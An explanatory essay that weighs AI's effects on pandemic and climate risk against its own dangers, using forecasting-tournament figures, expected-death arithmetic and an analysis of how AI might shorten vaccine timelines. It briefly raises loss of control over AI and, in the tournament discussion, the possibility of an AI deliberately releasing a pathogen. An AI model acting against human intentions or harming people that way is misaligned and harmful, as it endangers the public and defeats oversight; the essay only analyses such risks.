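# Does AI reduce pandemic and climate risk by more than it adds?

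## What is being weighed, and against what

Global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that does severe harm across the world, such as killing a large share of humanity. Pandemics and climate change are two of its best-known sources, and artificial intelligence (AI) can both reduce and increase the risk from each. AI tools can speed up vaccine design, but they can also make it easier for a malicious person to cause an epidemic. They can cut waste in power grids and factories, but the data centres they run in use a good deal of power. AI also creates dangers of its own. The main one is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions in ways people cannot stop.

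People who want AI sooner tend to point to the diseases and emissions it might help with, while people who want it later point to the epidemics and accidents it might cause. Deciding whether AI reduces risk overall requires weighing both lists together, and the two camps first have to agree on which benefits and harms to count, over which years, and compared with what alternative.

### Where the argument comes from

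*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), considers how AI could both reduce and add to global risk. "If AI were a pure liability, matters would be simple," he wrote in an earlier draft (Yudkowsky, 2006). He argued that people who underrate what intelligence can do will underrate AI's benefits along with its harms, and so may overlook the best available defence against other dangers.

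In the chapter, Yudkowsky criticizes what he calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, such as arguing that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake one the size of a city. The argument lacks any reason to think the system would want to bake one. Yudkowsky shows that the same fallacy can be used to argue against building a powerful AI, because it could wipe out humanity, or for building one, because it could invent medicines that save millions of lives. Neither conclusion follows until someone specifies which system they mean, what its aims are, and why they expect it to have those aims.

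Yudkowsky is now at the most pessimistic end of the debate. He and Nate Soares, who directs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis plainly, as the podcast interview *How to Stop an AI Apocalypse* notes. *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, from the campaign group PauseAI, quotes two eminent computer scientists on the same side. Stuart Russell expects people to lose control of AI if current methods continue, and Yoshua Bengio thinks a ban on powerful autonomous systems would be a good start. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, takes a milder view. It expects advanced AI to help with problems that now seem intractable, but still urges readers to work on the risks.

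Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, argues that AI adds one danger but helps against pandemics, climate change and asteroids, so that, taking all these dangers together, it improves humanity's chances. The 2023 essay *Existential Threats and Artificial Intelligence Solutions* considers much the same dangers, plus supervolcanoes, and concludes that AI is net-positive overall, but gives no probabilities. *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk* presents AI as the way out of a dangerous era that began in 1945 with the first use of a nuclear weapon.

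*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the watchdog AlgorithmWatch (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), argues that talk of AI as saviour or doom drives too much of this debate and weakens the governance of AI. The paper has a point about the tone, but the camps are closer on substance than they sound. Most of the people discussed above accept that AI both removes and adds risk, and disagree about how much it does of each.

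### How large the dangers are to begin with

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave his best guesses for existential risk over the next hundred years. Existential risk is narrower than catastrophic risk and covers only human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord restated the figures as 1 in 30 for pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for climate change. Engineered disease accounts for nearly all of the pandemic estimate. Ord put the risk from natural pandemics at about 1 in 10,000, according to MichaelA's 2020 forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*.

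On Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics pose about 33 times the existential risk that climate change does (arithmetic). He cautions in his caption that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If the pandemic estimate is three times too high and the climate estimate three times too low, the risks become 1 in 90 and about 1 in 333, and the ratio is still nearly four (arithmetic). MichaelA suspects that a factor of three is too narrow for a subject like this and wonders whether the true values could be ten to fifty times off. Errors that large would make the ranking itself doubtful.

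Ord did not issue new risk estimates in 2024, but he did describe how the risks had changed. He judged that climate risk had fallen. Emissions are heading for somewhere between the lower two of the four standard pathways, well below the highest, which many of the direst predictions assume. Climate scientists also now think that doubling carbon dioxide would likely cause 2.5–4°C of warming, a narrower range than the earlier 1.5–4.5°C. Ord found no clear direction for pandemic risk. Covid vaccines arrived within a year, much sooner than experts had expected. But governments spent little afterwards on defence against the next pandemic, and research that makes pathogens more dangerous continued roughly as before.

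Ord's estimate is one person's careful guess, while the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gathered forecasts from 169 people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran it from June to October. The participants were 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, and 80 experts, 14 of whom the institute counted as specialists in biological risk. Williams reports the biological results in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* For most questions, participants forecast alone and wrote down their reasons, then debated in teams and revised their forecasts. The institute asked about the worst pathogen scenarios only in short surveys before and after that process, because a written debate about how they might happen could be dangerous. The second survey received answers from 73 superforecasters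 but only 7 of the 14 specialists.

| Median forecast, by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity within five years | 3.63% | 8.14% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
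| Natural pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts and superforecasters nearly agree about natural catastrophe but disagree about engineered disease, and the gap widens as the outcome gets worse. The experts' median probability is about two and a half times the superforecasters' for an engineered pathogen that kills over 1% of humanity, nearly four times for one that kills a tenth, and a hundred times for one that causes extinction. The crux is how likely a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is to end the species. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for such a catastrophe gives roughly one in three for the experts and about one in eighty for the superforecasters. All these ratios are calculated from the medians, and the last two are rough because medians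 of separate questions do not strictly divide.

It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. Seven people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the institute had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. In a reply to a reader under Williams's post, the institute said it expected its specialists to be more worried than, say, people who attend a health-security conference. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views.

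Track records do not settle the disagreement either. The institute has since checked 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against events. It reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that the two groups scored almost the same, and that people's accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk.

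Numbers this small may also not mean much. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader pointed out that in its survey of the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute staff member replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and guessed that it was weaker among practised forecasters, though nobody had tested this.

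Older estimates do not narrow the range. Williams lists six for the risk that disease will cause human extinction or something close to it. They run from 0.01% to Ord's 3.3%, a factor of 330, though their definitions and end dates differ. So well-informed people disagree widely about the pandemic risk that AI is being weighed against.

### Three questions with separate answers

We can ask whether AI lowers pandemic risk on balance, whether it lowers climate risk on balance, and whether it lowers total catastrophic risk once we count the dangers of AI itself. In public debate, people tend to treat these as one question, so they take a good answer about vaccines as a good answer to all three.

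AI's effect on pandemic or climate risk can easily differ from its effect on total risk. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treats advanced AI as both a source of existential risk and a remedy for most other existential risks, so the total depends on how AI's own risk compares with the sum of the others. Ord's figure for AI that escapes human aims, 1 in 10, is larger than his pandemic and climate figures combined. A reader who accepts it could agree that AI will bring all the pandemic and climate benefits optimists expect and still conclude that it makes the world more dangerous. AI could also worsen climate risk but lower the total, for example if data centres raised emissions for decades while AI-built defences prevented an engineered pandemic that would have killed a tenth of humanity.

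### What to settle before counting

The decisions people actually make about AI are narrower than whether it is good for the world, and each requires weighing different benefits and harms.

A health ministry deciding whether to fund an AI vaccine-design programme can leave out the dangers of the big laboratories' next general-purpose models, because the laboratories will train those models whatever it decides. It has to weigh the vaccines against the programme's cost and any misuse the programme itself makes easier. A parliament debating whether to ban such training altogether has to count all the dangers and benefits of the models, because its decision affects whether they are trained. A company about to release a model is between these two cases. It has to consider uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools available without it. If rivals already offer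 something equivalent, the release changes little for good or ill. When the choice is about speed, the same systems arrive either way but at different dates, so the gain from going faster is only the benefit enjoyed in the years between.

Each of these decisions fixes a baseline, the world used for comparison, in which the AI in question is absent, slower or differently made. That world would keep changing, though people often picture it as the present day held still. Without further AI, vaccine makers would go on improving their methods, solar panels would go on getting cheaper, and biology would go on getting easier to misuse. Ord makes this last point about language models, arguing that skilled techniques were already spreading to people with less training and simpler laboratories, and that AI speeds up the process. The comparison should therefore count against AI only the danger added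 by that acceleration, not the whole danger from engineered disease.

Ord also distinguishes between two reasons why estimated climate risk fell. Countries cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which reduced the danger itself. Scientists also learned that the climate is probably less sensitive than the worst cases assumed, in which case the danger had been lower all along. Only the first kind of change can count as AI reducing risk. If an AI model helped to show that a feared outcome was never likely, people would have better information and perhaps make better decisions, but the model would not have made the climate any safer.

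The comparison depends on the period it covers. Ord's estimates cover the century to about 2120. The tournament's extinction questions run to 2100, but its forecasts of laboratory escapes and bioweapon attacks stop at 2050. Generating electricity for data centres produces emissions now, while a new battery material might take decades to offset them. A count that stopped in 2030 would include those emissions but miss most of the reduction.

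Finally, the comparison depends on the unit. Measured by existential risk, climate change looks small beside pandemics, because very few paths lead from warming to the end of humanity. The gap may be much narrower when measured by deaths, since heat, hunger and flooding can kill a great many people without threatening the species. Ord says his figures leave such harms out. Converting tonnes of carbon, deaths and extinction into a common unit is a separate problem, but an argument should at least avoid switching between them partway through.

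### The sum, with a small example

With those choices made, the net effect is short to write down:

net effect = sum over all risks of (probability with AI − probability without AI) × severity

Each probability is the chance that the event happens during the chosen period, and severity is the harm if it does, measured here in deaths. Multiplying the two gives expected deaths, so the total is the change in expected deaths that AI causes. A negative total means that AI removes more risk than it adds.

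In the example below, the two pandemic figures in the "without AI" column are the superforecasters' medians. Everything else is invented to show how the calculation works. Each catastrophe kills 800 million people, a tenth of a population of about 8 billion.

| Catastrophe | Without AI | With AI | Change in expected deaths (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 1.0% | 0.5% | −4.0 million |
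| Engineered pandemic | 0.8% | 1.0% | +1.6 million |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.20% | 0.15% | −0.4 million |
| AI's own dangers | 0% | 0.5% | +4.0 million |
| Total | | | +1.2 million |

In this invented world, AI lowers expected deaths from pandemics by 2.4 million and from climate change by 0.4 million, but total expected deaths still rise.

The biorisk experts' starting figures are 0.85% for natural pandemics and 3% for engineered ones. If we use these instead of the superforecasters' figures, and still assume that AI halves natural risk and raises engineered risk by a quarter, AI prevents 3.4 million expected deaths from natural pandemics but adds 6 million from engineered ones, a net increase of 2.6 million (arithmetic). People who agree about AI's effects can still disagree about whether it helps, because they start with different views of how much of the danger is engineered.

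On the superforecasters' figures, for every 1% that AI cuts from natural pandemic risk, it can add up to 1.25% to engineered pandemic risk before the combined risk rises. On the experts' figures, that limit works out to about 0.28%. Both limits would be higher if they counted the protection that faster vaccines would give against engineered disease.

The formula wrongly treats severity as fixed. A faster vaccine mostly reduces the number of people an outbreak kills, rather than preventing the outbreak. We can fix this by splitting each danger by size. A pandemic that kills 80 million and one that kills 800 million become separate rows, and the vaccine moves probability from the worse row to the milder one. Climate change should be split too, by level of warming, since nobody expects it to be a single event that either happens or doesn't.

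Filling in the table from several people's estimates is also unwise. The Forecasting Research Institute noted in its announcement that forecasters who gave a high risk for AI tended to give high risks for biology and nuclear weapons too. Combining a worried forecaster's pandemic estimates with a calm forecaster's AI estimate would therefore make AI's net effect look better than either of them believes it is.

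### An older method for risks against risks

This approach has a precedent in health and environmental policy. In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener collected cases in which a measure to reduce one danger had created another, and proposed that regulators analyse the two together. They called the danger a policy aims to reduce the "target risk" and the danger it creates the "countervailing risk". Chlorinating drinking water is a standard example. Chlorine kills the microbes that cause cholera and typhoid, but it leaves by-products that may cause some cancers. A regulator who considered only the cancers would make the serious mistake of stopping chlorination.

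Graham and Wiener sorted such trade-offs by asking whether the new risk is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. AI produces several combinations. Faster vaccine development and easier-to-start epidemics both affect the same kind of harm in much the same population, so subtracting one effect from the other is straightforward in principle. A data centre that pollutes one town's air while its software saves fuel in another country moves harm between people, and a net total doesn't show who is harmed. Loss of control over AI is a different kind of harm. Graham and Wiener also urged regulators to look for options that reduce both risks, as a better way of treating water might, before settling for a trade between them.

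The evidence carries over less well. Epidemiologists can count typhoid cases, but as Yudkowsky observed, there are no actuarial statistics for AI like those for asteroid strikes. He thought this made the danger more worrying. It also makes it easier to miscalculate AI's net effect on risk without anyone noticing.

### Three errors that spoil the sum

One common mistake is to compare a potential gain with a forecast loss. *Existential Threats and Artificial Intelligence Solutions* bases its case almost wholly on what AI can or could do, such as finding new diseases in online reviews, designing batteries and helping negotiators agree. These benefits can't be compared directly with a forecaster's 3% chance of an engineered catastrophe, because the forecaster has already allowed for the ways it might not happen. If a tool could save a million lives but has a one in ten chance of reaching the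 people who need it in time, its expected benefit is 100,000 lives. People make the same mistake against AI when they list everything a malicious user could attempt and treat the list as a prediction.

The tournament's early results suggest how much the gains may need to be discounted. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes a year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the actual figure at 0.01 million, so the forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60. Green hydrogen also cost far more than either group expected. Yet the same people underestimated AI's progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. Much of AI's promised help with climate and disease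 depends on physical plant, which fell short of expectations in these cases even as software exceeded them.

Baselines can also change in the middle of an argument. An advocate may credit AI with every vaccine it helps to design, as if nobody would have made one otherwise, but count against it only the small extra help it gives a bioterrorist beyond what a library offers. A critic may do the reverse. The 2023 essay changes its baseline more subtly. It responds to an open letter that asked for a six-month halt to the most advanced AI work by describing the dangers of not pursuing advanced AI at all. Those dangers may be real, but the case against a six-month halt has to rest on the six months of benefits it would forgo.

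The hardest error to spot is counting AI twice. Tournament participants gave what Williams calls all-things-considered forecasts, which already include whatever they expected from future technology. The forecasting teams most often put the historical rate of pandemics that kill over 1% of humanity at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20–24% chance of one by 2100. The median forecasts for natural pathogens were 3.63% and 8.14%. Most forecasters had set their estimates below the historical rate, usually to account for better medicine and faster vaccines, so anyone who now subtracts the benefit of AI's vaccines from 3.63% may be subtracting some of it a second time.

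The harm side has the same problem. Most teams expected technology to make dangerous pathogens easier to produce. The biorisk experts also gave much higher odds of engineered catastrophe than the superforecasters did, although the two groups' forecasts for laboratory escapes and bioweapon attacks were fairly similar. Williams suggests that the experts may have had other routes in mind, including an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen. If so, part of their 3% belongs in the row for AI's own dangers, and entering it in both rows counts the same risk twice. McAleese points out that Ord's 1 in 10 already assumes people will put serious effort into making AI safe, so lowering it further for that effort would also be double-counting.

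Nobody can say exactly how much of AI's effect these baselines already include. The 2022 forecasters plainly expected less AI than arrived, so their figures include some of its effects and miss others, and no fixed correction can account for this. Each forecaster would have to answer every question twice, once for a world with the AI under discussion and once for a world without it. Williams recommends such conditional questions for future tournaments, though with policies in mind.

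## How AI could reduce deaths in pandemics

AI can reduce deaths in a pandemic mainly by getting medical countermeasures (vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests) to people sooner. How much time it saves depends on which steps it speeds up, how long those steps used to take, and what still delays the response once they are faster.

Scientists developed COVID-19 vaccines faster than any earlier vaccine, so they are the usual benchmark for speed. The virus's genetic sequence became public on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December. By then the world had recorded 1.6 million COVID-19 deaths, according to *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), a report by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. In 2021 CEPI proposed the 100 Days Mission, which the G7 and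 G20 governments endorsed. Its aim, according to CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission*, is to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and manufacture at scale within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat.

CEPI's plan allows about five weeks to adapt a prototype vaccine already developed against a related virus, eight weeks to test it in people, and one week for emergency approval for those at highest risk. Regulators would approve it based on a good immune response, before anyone knew how many infections it prevented. So most of the time saved would come from work done before the outbreak and from a change in the evidence regulators accept. CEPI acknowledges that this brings safety risks and wants them assessed before a pandemic starts.

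CEPI also estimated that developers could cut the time to 250–300 days just by combining the best practices of 2020, if they already had experience with a related virus and a suitable vaccine technology. That range is the right baseline for measuring what AI adds to the next response, because much of the improvement on 326 days requires no new AI.

### Detecting and characterising the pathogen

Mark Lucera, CEPI's director of strategy, points out in *From pandemic to preparedness* (2026) that the 100 days start only once someone has detected and characterised the threat. If a virus spreads unnoticed for a month, the response starts a month late, however fast the laboratories work afterwards.

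Health agencies already use AI to detect outbreaks. Some systems search news reports and other public sources for signs of unusual illness. One of them, HealthMap, flagged early COVID-19 cases in China as a cluster of pneumonia of unknown cause, according to *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The alert didn't prevent the pandemic, since alerts help only if officials act on them. AI models can also quickly check a genetic sequence against known pathogens. Predicting how dangerous an unfamiliar pathogen is would be more useful, but the National Academies think that will take larger and better datasets than scientists now have.

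The Ebola outbreak that Congo declared in May 2026 has created an urgent need for good forecasts. It is caused by the rare Bundibugyo virus, for which there is no licensed vaccine. In September, CEPI awarded US$3.9 million to three projects that will turn surveillance, laboratory, genetic and population-movement data into forecasts for the people running the response (*New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling*, 2026). Whether the forecasts will save lives is still unknown, and response teams will still have to reach the places where they are needed safely. AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) reports that the outbreak is in a remote region where armed violence has also affected health workers, and that new cases keep appearing among people whom nobody was monitoring after contact with a patient.

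### Designing vaccines and antibodies

A vaccine trains the immune system on an antigen, usually a piece of the pathogen. Designers need to know the antigen's shape, and often have to alter the antigen so that it holds the shape that provokes the best immune response. Before COVID-19, Jason McLellan and Barney Graham had already found suitable alterations for a related coronavirus, MERS, after years of laboratory work. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech could use the same alterations in their COVID-19 vaccines.

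Researchers published the structure of the new virus's spike protein on 15 February 2020, five weeks after the sequence came out. The National Academies judge that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, could now predict the structure of a similar virus's spike protein in hours. This would probably have made little difference to Moderna. By the usual account, it designed its vaccine in days, and it had produced its first batches within 42 days of the sequence's release, a week after the structure was published.

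AI should help more with a virus from a family that nobody has studied closely, where it might replace some of the years of work that MERS required. The National Academies expect generative AI to explore many more ways of stabilising an antigen than researchers could test by hand. But the models learn from existing data, and scientists have little data on such families.

SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine, is the best evidence so far that a computer-designed vaccine can succeed. Researchers at the University of Washington designed it during the pandemic, before the recent advances in AI. It became the first computationally designed protein medicine to complete a Phase III trial, the large final test of safety and efficacy, and regulators approved it for emergency use.

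There is much less evidence for newer methods. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and its spin-out company DIOSynVax have run the first human trial of a vaccine whose antigen was designed entirely by AI. The vaccine is meant to protect against a group of coronaviruses, including some that have not yet infected people. The 39 volunteers tolerated it well, but their immune responses were modest and variable, according to Technology Networks' *AI Vaccine Research Surges as the First AI-Designed Vaccine Enters Trials*. Neutralising antibodies against the Delta and Omicron variants rose slightly, and activity against the original strain and the older SARS virus was limited. It is hard to tell what the new vaccine added, because all the volunteers had already had two or three COVID-19 vaccine doses and joined during Omicron waves.

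The trial mainly tested safety, and a second study of around 200 people should provide more evidence about immunity. Andrew Pollard, who directs the Oxford Vaccine Group and was not involved, found the animal results compelling. He told the BBC that the real test will be in people, whose immune systems have been shaped by years of infections (interview carried by MyJoyOnline, *'World-first' vaccine designed by artificial intelligence*).

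Antibody treatments may gain more from AI than vaccines do. In 2020 developers had to find people who had caught the virus, pick out the right immune cells from their blood and isolate the antibodies. The National Academies expect future tools to let scientists design antibodies on a computer from the viral sequence alone. They also note that making a single protein from a digital design is much easier than making a working virus from one, which in this respect favours defence over misuse.

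In *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness*, Wahome describes CEPI's plan to bring many of these tools together in a Pandemic Preparedness Engine, which would combine data on outbreaks, virus genetics, vaccine designs, trials and safety. The engine would assess whether a new pathogen could cause a pandemic and propose vaccine designs in minutes, hours or days instead of months. CEPI intends to train it first on hundreds of studies of high-risk virus families, including the coronaviruses and the families that contain Ebola and Lassa fever. Researchers around the world would be vetted to guard against misuse, then use the engine through regional computing hubs. PREPAIR-VAC (2026), a four-year project with European Union funding, began similar work on rapid vaccine design in October. Both projects are at the planning stage.

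Safeguards can also delay research. McLellan told the National Academies that vaccine researchers working on mpox could not use AlphaFold 3 at first, because its developers planned to block the design of certain viral sequences. The researchers got access after several weeks, which is longer than Moderna is usually said to have taken to design its COVID-19 vaccine.

### Trials and approval

Human trials and regulatory review took up 223 of the 326 days, or 68%. Pfizer and BioNTech began their first human trial on 23 April 2020, day 103. Testing was already much faster than usual: according to CEPI, a Phase III trial typically takes 26 to 48 months, but those for the first authorised COVID-19 vaccines took about four months.

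AI has one well-documented success here. Staff must check a trial's data for errors and gaps before anyone can analyse it. Pfizer used an AI-enabled system to finalise its trial database 22 hours after the last entries, roughly 20 to 41 days sooner than the typical three to six weeks. The figures come from the company, and the comparison does not separate the software's effect from the extra effort people make in a pandemic, but saving even half that time would be a real gain.

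CEPI and PATH, a global health organisation, have since assessed AI tools that draft trial protocols, the documents that set out who takes part, what they receive and what researchers will measure. Regulators have to accept a protocol before the first injection. In December 2025 the two organisations invited companies to submit tools, and received ten proposals. A committee scored these in February 2026 on technical performance, regulatory compliance, document quality, ease of use and readiness for use, including in poorer settings.

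The committee's shortlisted companies worked from the same outbreak scenario. Each had to produce a draft protocol, a consent form and one other document, which reviewers checked for completeness, quality and practical usefulness. Wairimu (2026), in *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials*, reports that several tools sped up early drafting but that some gaps still needed substantial work by experts. She doesn't say how much time the tools saved. CEPI and PATH are planning a controlled pilot to measure this. Until then, it won't be clear whether faster drafting lets trials start weeks earlier or only leaves reviewers with more to correct.

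Biology limits how fast other parts of a trial can go. A full immune response takes two to three weeks to develop. In an efficacy trial, researchers also have to wait until enough participants have caught the disease before they can compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. CEPI hopes to find early markers in the blood that predict protection, partly by using computer modelling, so that regulators would not have to wait for infections to accumulate. Finding reliable markers before the next outbreak might be AI's most valuable contribution to trials, though regulators would have to trust them.

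The Ebola outbreak shows how long testing can still take. The first Bundibugyo vaccine had entered human trials by 23 July (Gavi, *The world's first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials*, 2026). Efficacy testing of a vaccine designed for the virus did not begin until 30 November, 130 days later (CEPI, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026). Counting from the declaration in May, the 100-day mark had passed by early September at the latest. Between 13 September and 30 November, confirmed cases in Congo rose from about 7,200 to over 12,100, and deaths from about 3,500 to nearly 6,000.

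### Manufacture and delivery

CEPI's *AI projects* lists using data from vaccine production to make production faster and more efficient. This is still an aim. It could get more doses out of an existing factory, but it would do little for a region that has no factory.

The large gains in vaccine speed in 2020 came from having equipment ready and being willing to lose money. BioNTech adapted facilities it had built for cancer treatments and produced its first experimental batches within a week, which usually takes several months. AstraZeneca began commercial-scale production in early summer, while its vaccine was still in trials and might have failed.

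Delivery was slower, especially in poorer countries. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, struggled with a lack of early funding, export bans and difficulty expanding production. By the end of 2021, more than 40 countries had failed to reach COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of their people. The National Academies list helping to allocate resources as one of AI's uses in disease surveillance, but better allocation can't lift an export ban or pay for doses. Access is a concern again in Congo, where Doctors Without Borders has called for any successful Ebola vaccine to be affordable and plentiful.

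### How much time a faster step saves

If AI makes one part of a process faster, the rest still takes as long as before. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, and it applies equally well to vaccines:

new time = old time × (1 − s + s/k)

Here s is the share of the original time spent on work that AI speeds up, and k is how many times faster that work becomes. That work then takes s/k of the original time, and the rest still takes 1 − s.

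Suppose AI had made a quarter of the 326-day COVID-19 timeline ten times faster. That quarter would have shrunk from 81.5 days to about 8, cutting the total to about 253 days, a saving of about 73. Even if AI had done that quarter of the work instantly, it would have saved only about 82 days.

| Share of the 326 days that AI speeds up | Days saved if twice as fast | Days saved if ten times as fast | Days saved if instant |
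|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (everything up to Moderna's first batches) | 21 | 38 | 42 |
| 25% | 41 | 73 | 82 |
| 50% | 82 | 147 | 163 |
| 77% | 126 | 226 | 251 |

The figures in the table are all arithmetic, and they show why faster design alone can't deliver a vaccine in 100 days. To cut the timeline from 326 days to 100, AI would have to make 77% of it ten times faster, including most of the testing as well as the laboratory work. The saving also depends on the baseline. If good practice alone had already cut the timeline to 250 days, making a quarter of it ten times faster would save only 56 days.

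The formula assumes that steps follow one another. In 2020 developers ran many of them at the same time, and speeding up one step doesn't shorten the total time if a parallel step still finishes later. Pfizer, for example, prepared its application to the British regulator while the trial was still running, so writing it faster might not have brought approval forward by the same amount.

The formula can also make AI look less useful than it is. Its list of steps is fixed, but an AI model that found a reliable marker of protection could remove a long wait. The formula also leaves out the time lost when a candidate fails its efficacy trial, which can be months. An AI tool that picked better candidates could therefore save a lot of time on average without making any single step faster.

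### From days saved to deaths averted

The best available estimate of how many deaths earlier vaccination could prevent comes from Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*. They fitted a model of the virus's spread to excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. They then simulated the pandemic with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the virus's genetic sequence became public and 232 days earlier than it actually started, and counted the deaths averted by the end of 2021.

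If countries had kept the same restrictions they actually had, starting vaccination earlier would have averted 8.33 million deaths (credible interval 7.70 to 8.68 million), or 57% of the excess deaths in the period. More plausibly, governments would have reopened sooner once they had a vaccine, which would have reduced the benefit.

| Millions of deaths averted by the end of 2021 | 100-day vaccine only | With more manufacturing and stronger health systems as well |
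|---|---|---|
| Same restrictions as in reality | 8.33 | 11.01 |
| Restrictions lifted gradually after vaccination targets, schools first | 7.12 | 10.30 |
| Restrictions lifted within two months of reaching vaccination targets | 5.76 | 9.20 |

The middle column assumes that each country rolls out vaccines as it actually did, but 232 days earlier. Manufacturers would have had to produce doses as quickly in April 2020 as they did that December, after preparing for most of a year. Rich countries would still have received vaccines first. The right-hand column assumes that supply never runs short and that every country vaccinates at least 40% of its people in the first year. Barnsley and colleagues think the 11.01 million figure is unlikely, since countries with that much vaccine would probably have reopened earlier.

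Dividing 8.33 million deaths by 232 days gives about 36,000 deaths averted for each day saved, so the 73 days in the example would have averted about 2.6 million. Using 5.76 million deaths instead gives about 1.8 million. These estimates are rough because a day saved just before a large wave averts more deaths than one saved during a lull. Saving 73 days would have moved the start of vaccination from 8 December to 26 September 2020, ahead of the northern winter, so proportional scaling may well understate the benefit.

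Barnsley and colleagues acknowledge that earlier vaccination might have changed how people behaved and how the virus evolved. For instance, Omicron-like variants could have appeared sooner and weakened the vaccines' protection. CEPI helped fund the study, though the researchers say they kept full control of it. I would not trust the second digit of any of these estimates, but millions of deaths is a believable scale for a pandemic like COVID-19.

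More manufacturing and stronger health systems would have averted 2.68 million deaths (arithmetic) on top of the 8.33 million averted by a 100-day vaccine, about as many as the 73 days would. The comparison is loose, because the 2.68 million assumes a 100-day vaccine is already in place. Still, a government spending on pandemic defence could apparently save as many lives through factories and clinics as through a considerable speed-up from AI. Most of the deaths averted by a 100-day vaccine, 4.80 million of the 8.33 million, would have been in lower-middle-income countries.

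### Why the gains might be much larger

People who expect more from AI can fairly object that a quarter of the timeline is too little. Besides design, its most familiar use, AI could help to draft protocols, choose trial sites, clean data, spot side effects, prepare applications to regulators and run factories. If the work that took up half of the 326 days were done ten times faster, AI would save 147 days and, by the same proportional scaling, prevent about 5.3 million deaths (arithmetic).

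AI could also help researchers do more of the work before an outbreak. The 100-day plan relies on a library of prototype vaccines covering many virus families, and AI could make each prototype cheaper and quicker to develop. A vaccine that protected against a whole family of viruses, as the Cambridge team hopes theirs will, could already be designed, through early testing and in storage when a new member of the family first infected people.

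This is a reasonable argument, and AI has often progressed faster than forecasters expected. But the only measured saving from use in an emergency is still Pfizer's data cleaning. Much of the rest depends on someone paying for prototypes, trial networks and factories between pandemics.

### Money and coordination in 2026

Governments have been cutting that spending. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, an independent body that tracks the 100 Days Mission, warned in January that readiness was becoming more fragile. Its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) found the 100-day target still out of reach in many areas. The United States, Britain, Germany and France had reduced funding for international health and research. The United States had also closed Project NextGen, one of its main programmes for new countermeasures, and a group of research centres looking for antiviral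 drugs.

The secretariat found that many candidates in the development pipeline were stuck in early stages, with few moving into mid-stage trials. For many virus families, early research had not led to products ready for testing in people. AI's contribution is most advanced in early research, so at current funding levels it could simply add to the candidates already stuck there. The secretariat also found that the arrangements for starting a coordinated response had not been tested enough.

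*Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) quotes Jimmy Rosen, who heads the antiviral developer READDI, calling preparedness "a funding problem, not a science problem". It also quotes James Anderson of the INTREPID Alliance, which promotes antiviral development, who blames policy and incentives. Both want more investment in antivirals, so they have an interest in saying this, but the stalled antiviral pipeline supports their view.

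Nonetheless, the secretariat thinks AI could significantly shorten development, and argues that tight budgets make it more important to use AI well. Cheaper discovery would help if funders spent the savings on later stages. There has been other progress. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, though they were still negotiating its rules on sharing pathogens and benefits when the secretariat reported. African countries have strengthened their regulators and expanded vaccine manufacturing.

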